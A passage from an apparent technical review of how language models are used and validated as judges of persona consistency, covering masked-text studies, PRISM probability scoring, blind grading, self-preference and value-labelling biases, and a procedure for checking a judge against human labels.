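The masked essays give some idea of what the model was responding to. Harbison and Goel kept function words such as "I" and "not", emotion words, some words about thinking, and punctuation. They replaced almost everything else with underscores, so "I'm living my life the way I want to" became "I'm \_ my \_ the \_ I \_ to". The average essay kept 471 of its 672 words.

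Masking nearly halved the correlation for conscientiousness, so the model's labels for that trait probably depended on what people wrote about, perhaps deadlines or coursework. The correlation for agreeableness hardly changed, so the model did about as well on that trait with little more than the words a dictionary might count. In the research on people, anger words were the best single sign of agreeableness, and masking left those words in place, so the two findings are consistent.

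This doesn't prove that the model used emotion words when it had the whole essay, because it may have relied on the topic and turned to emotion words only when the topic was gone.

In the student introductions, extraversion was the only trait that models detected at all regularly. The correlation was significant in seven of ten combinations of model and prompt before masking and in two afterwards. The forum's template asked about hobbies, so mentioning friends or team sports may have been enough for a "high" label. A persona judge that labels text this way might reject an introverted character who mentions watching a football match alone.

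Asking a judge for its reasons is a poor way to find out which words affected its grade. Harbison and Goel had GPT-4o-mini explain its extraversion labels for the 226 introductions. With an ordinary prompt, half of the explanations referred to topics or demographic details. When the prompt told the model to consider only writing style, word choice and language patterns, 32% of explanations still did.

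The instruction changed the explanations but did not consistently make the labels more accurate across models. The explanations also didn't help identify which labels were right. With the ordinary prompt, sport or fitness came up 14 times in explanations of correct "high" labels and 14 times in explanations of incorrect ones. Only one person sorted the explanations, and some of the choices were debatable. For example, one explanation classed as linguistic cited a focus on academic interests, which sounds more like a topic.

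A persona judge's reasons are useful for catching mistakes, because a reader can check whether the contradiction the judge describes exists. But the reasons can't show that the grade depended on that contradiction. To test this, a researcher would have to remove the contradictory sentence and have the judge grade the reply again.

### One grade or three smaller ones

Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, used three tests to check whether judges can recognize when a reply fits an assigned persona. The easy test shows each reply once with the persona it was written for and once with the opposite persona. The hard test uses near misses, such as an extravert's reply paired with an agreeable persona. The third test uses characters such as Pinocchio, with one suitable reply and several unsuitable ones.

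In direct grading, a judge reads the persona, the conversation and the reply, and grades the fit from 1 to 5. In PRISM, Li and colleagues' alternative, the judge answers three narrower questions: what the reply is trying to do, how it treats the other person, and how it is worded. For each question, the judge can answer that the reply fits the persona, is unclear or goes against it. If the persona is agreeable, the options for how the reply treats the other person are roughly "warm", "hard to tell" and "blunt".

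PRISM doesn't have the model write an answer. It uses the probability that the model gives to each option:

fit = P(fits) / (P(fits) + P(unclear) + P(goes against))

PRISM score = average fit over the three questions

If the three fits are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, the score is 0.7. This table shows some results on the hard test, where each suitable reply is compared with two near misses. The people rated a sample of 50 of these groups of three replies.

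| Judge | Pairs in the right order (ties count half) | Suitable reply ranked first (ties count as failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, direct | 58.3% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1, PRISM | 75.9% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5, direct | 71.7% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5, PRISM | 80.9% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.4, direct | 78.9% | 44.6% |
| People | 90.5% | 75.0% |

The last column makes PRISM look far better than GPT-5.4, but much of this difference comes from ties. Grades from 1 to 5 often tie, whereas probabilities almost never do. Ranking three replies at random would put the right one first 33% of the time, so Llama's 3.9% can only mean that it gave many replies the same grade. On the easy test, one can calculate the share of ties:

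share of ties = 2 × (score with ties as half − score with ties as failures)

For Llama, this is 2 × (70.85% − 55.20%), or about 31%. For GPT-5.4 it is 3%.

When ties count as half, Qwen with PRISM is slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 on the hard test and slightly behind on the other two. PRISM therefore seems to make a small, cheap judge about as good as a large one. It needs the model's probabilities, though, so it is most practical with open models.

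Why PRISM works is less clear, because it both splits the question into three aspects and replaces written grades with probabilities. Just mentioning the three aspects in a direct-grading prompt lowered Qwen's score on the hard test from 71.7% to 68.8%. Averaging the three answers isn't always best. On the easy test, Llama scored 95% using only the question about wording and 93% using all three. If wording alone identifies the persona this well, that test may largely measure whether a judge can recognize tone.

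The people in the table were three graduate students in language technology, who saw the persona, as the judges did. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was between 0.57 and 0.69, much higher than among *PersonaLLM*'s readers. They still failed to rank the suitable reply first in a quarter of the hard groups.

Some of those groups may not have a clear right answer. In one example, an agreeable persona has just finished a book with a friend's help. One of the replies counted as wrong, written for an extravert, thanks the friend warmly and offers to take them out to dinner, as many agreeable people would.

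### Should the judge see the persona?

A judge model that is given the persona can compare its words with those of the reply, much as an overlap score does, so it could accept a reply that only echoes the persona. Li and colleagues' tests aren't designed to detect this error, because their unsuitable replies mostly express a different personality rather than repeat the right persona's description without following it.

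One precaution is blind grading, in which the judge rates a trait without knowing the persona and the researcher then compares the rating with the persona. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) used a blind judge in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, which studies models that imitate users based on material such as a real conversation with a chatbot.

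Each simulated person filled in an 18-item personality questionnaire, chose what to do in 30 everyday situations, and answered 18 open questions about their behavior. The choices had fixed scores, so they needed no judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the open answers on a scale from 1 to 5. It received the question, the answer and a description of each score, but not the persona. For assertiveness, the scale ran from following others throughout (1) to persuading others despite disagreement (5).

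Zhang and colleagues used three groups of personas: 75 famous people and fictional characters, and 100 users from each of two collections of chatbot conversations. The questionnaire scores correlated with the choices at 0.80, 0.79 and 0.69 in the three groups, and with the judge's grades at 0.71, 0.67 and 0.59. The correlations with the grades may be lower because the judge made errors, or because free answers reveal less about a trait than choices designed to measure it.

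Correlation ignores differences in level, so adding one point to every grade a judge gives would not change it. Zhang and colleagues also calculated concordance, which penalizes such differences, and the judge's figures fell to 0.59, 0.49 and 0.42. For respectfulness in one group of chatbot users, the correlation was 0.79 but the concordance was 0.43. A researcher could use grades like these to compare personas, but a rule such as "4 or more counts as respectful" would be risky.

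For the famous people and characters, Zhang and colleagues also compared the models' questionnaire answers with personality ratings by visitors to a fan website. The correlation was 0.95 when the prompt stated the traits, but about 0.30 when it contained only dialogue or a description based on dialogue.

Yet even with raw dialogue, the simulated people's answers and behavior agreed with their own questionnaires at 0.74. A model can evidently invent a coherent character who is not much like the original. When the prompt states the traits, as in Serapio-García and colleagues' study of status updates, questionnaire and behavior may also agree partly because the model is following the same words in both.

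A judge that can't see the persona description can still be misled by a reply that repeats it. A model told that it is assertive can write "I'm an assertive person", and the judge may score it as assertive for that claim alone. The judge is instructed to score only concrete behavior and to ignore vivid writing and length, which should help. A blind judge also can't catch biographical errors, such as a reply that gives Ethan the wrong home state, because it doesn't have the correct facts.

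Measuring how much difference blind grading makes would require the same judge to grade the same replies with and without seeing the persona. Zhang and colleagues didn't do this, and neither did Li and colleagues, who showed the persona to both judges and people.

### Other sources of bias

A judge may also give higher grades to text written by the model it runs on or a closely related one, a bias called self-preference. Zhang and colleagues regraded answers with two more judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2, and the resulting correlations differed by only 0.019 on average. This suggests that the choice of judge mattered little, but it doesn't rule out self-preference. GLM-5.1 wrote some of the answers, and if GLM-5.2 had added half a point to each of their grades, the correlation between those grades and the questionnaire would have stayed the same.

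Model judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes. In the study of 25 models' self-reports, the questionnaire results matched model judges' ratings much better than human ratings. A second model judge therefore can't replace human ratings.

The rubric can change the results. When Li and colleagues replaced the 5-point scale with a 7-point one, the accuracy of direct grading changed noticeably for several judges. Making the judges' output more random also affected accuracy. Neither result shows how much a judge's grades would change if the rubric described the same trait differently.

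### Grading values

Values are harder to grade than tone because the same sentence can plausibly be read as expressing several values. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* tested 21 models on 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's values. Two other models supplied the reference labels, and two people then labelled each text independently.

People's labels matched the reference labels 78.1% of the time (kappa = 0.756) but matched each other only 62.4% of the time (kappa = 0.582). The study included only texts on which the two labelling models agreed, and they had agreed on about a third of the texts they both labelled. The kappa of 0.756 therefore applies to unusually clear examples, and it doesn't necessarily mean that the reference labels were better than the people's.

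For those examples, however, the reference labels seem sound. Both people confirmed the label for 611 texts and agreed with each other on 624, so they agreed on a different value for only 13. Most disagreements with the label seem to have come from just one of the two people.

The 20 models with reliable output chose the reference value 68.3% of the time and included it in their top three 89.2% of the time. In about half of their errors, they chose a value next to the reference value on Schwartz's circle. Many errors went mainly in one direction. For example, the models labelled 29.5% of the universalism (concern for everyone) texts as benevolence (kindness to particular people), but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism.

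A judge with this bias would make a persona that cares about all of humanity seem to care mainly about its friends, and averaging more replies wouldn't correct this. If the scorer made the same mistake, it could also affect rankings like those in *STONIC*, where universalism came far below benevolence in written answers. The bias varies greatly between models. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, while the best model, Gemma-4-26B, chose the right value for 85.9% of all texts. The models were given only the names of the values, whereas the people also had definitions and examples, so a fuller rubric might reduce the bias.

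Other judges often miss values that a text expresses. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025) compared prompted models with a classifier trained on human labels at finding the five moral foundations in tweets and Reddit comments. Claude Sonnet 4 missed only 15% to 18% of the texts with any moral content, but 65% to 70% of those about sanctity (also called purity) and 54% to 68% of those about loyalty. GPT-4o-mini missed about 90% of the Reddit comments about either foundation. A developer who used such a judge might wrongly conclude that a loyal persona had stopped expressing loyalty.

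The standard was demanding because a text counted as about loyalty if even one annotator had marked it, so a judge that agreed with the majority would still have missed many of these texts. The trained classifier's advantage is also hard to measure. For sanctity in the Reddit comments, the results list a miss rate of 13% and a recall of 57%, which can't both be true at the same cut-off. The classifier's F1 score was 0.44 and Claude Sonnet 4's was 0.33, a smaller advantage than the miss rates suggest.

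*From Lexicons to Large Language Models* compares prompted large language models with dictionaries, custom-built classifiers and fine-tuned language models on four datasets, for properties such as empathy, resilience and positive or negative sentiment. The prompted models matched or exceeded the established supervised methods, and their results were more consistent.

These findings are compatible, because a model may recognize positive sentiment easily and still have trouble with sanctity, which people express and label in many ways. Together, the two studies support using a judge instead of a dictionary for many psychological properties, but a judge that works for empathy may not work for loyalty. Neither study tested whether a model keeps an assigned persona.

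Some values are hard to grade because nearly every chatbot expresses them. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) had a model identify the values in chatbot replies, then had three people check 100 examples of each value. At least one of the three agreed with the model on 99% of the examples for violence and 97% for deception, but on only 54% for curiosity and 38% for empathy.

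Arora and colleagues suggest that people expect any assistant to be empathetic and mention empathy only when a reply shows more of it than usual. The model may also have graded replies as empathetic when they were not. Either way, a high grade for empathy is weak evidence that an empathetic persona had any effect. Researchers can instead show the model and the human raters two replies to the same question, one with the persona and one without, and ask which is more empathetic.

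### How to check a judge

Before relying on a judge, a researcher should have at least two people label each reply in a sample of the kind it will grade. The labellers should have a "no evidence" option and should not know which model or prompt produced each reply. The researcher should first check how well the labellers agree, because a judge can't be shown to be accurate against labels that people barely agree on. Agreement was that low for some of Abdulhai and colleagues' conversations. The choice of labellers also matters, because *From Lexicons to Large Language Models* found that people's accuracy depended on whether their cognitive or emotional abilities suited the property they were labelling.

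The sample needs enough inconsistent replies. In the earlier example of 100 mostly consistent replies, 84% agreement gave a kappa of only 0.11. The uncertainty of such a figure is roughly:

standard error of kappa = √(agreement × (1 − agreement) / number of replies) / (1 − chance agreement)

The standard error of kappa here is about 0.20, so the true kappa could plausibly be from −0.29 to 0.51. If half of the replies had been inconsistent, it would have been only 0.07.

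A simple solution is to have people check equal numbers of accepted and rejected replies, then weight the results by how many replies the judge accepted and rejected in total. Suppose a judge accepts 900 of 1,000 replies, and people find that 45 of 50 accepted replies and 20 of 50 rejected replies are consistent. The estimated number of consistent replies is 900 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.4 = 850, or 85% rather than the judge's 90%. The judge rejected only 60 of the estimated 150 inconsistent replies, yet its agreement with people would still be 87%, with a kappa of about 0.41.

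The researcher should then test the judge on pairs of replies that differ in only one respect. For the cautious financial chatbot, they might look like this:

| Difference | First reply | Second reply | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Put your savings into it." | "Don't put your savings into it." | The second gets a higher grade |
| Synonym | "A cautious investor would wait." | "A prudent investor would wait." | Both get the same grade |
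| Echo | "Put it all in." | "As a cautious adviser who puts safety first, I say put it all in." | Both get the same low grade |

The judge should grade each reply separately, so that it can't see what has changed, and more than once, so that the researcher can tell a real difference from random variation. Dozens of pairs on different subjects would be better than one of each kind.

Grading the echo pairs both with and without the persona shows where an error comes from. If the copied description raises the grade from 1.5 to 2.5 when the judge sees the persona, but only from 1.5 to 1.6 when it grades caution without seeing the persona, the judge is probably matching the reply to the persona's wording. If the grade rises by a full point in both cases, the judge is taking the chatbot's description of itself as evidence of caution, and hiding the persona won't fix the error.

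To test for self-preference, a researcher should have at least two models grade their own and each other's replies, and have people grade the same replies. If each model rates its own replies higher than the people and the other model do, the researcher should use a third model as the judge. Repeating the test with a reworded rubric shows whether the results depend on its phrasing. The researcher should keep the labelled replies and pairs to run again whenever the judge model changes.
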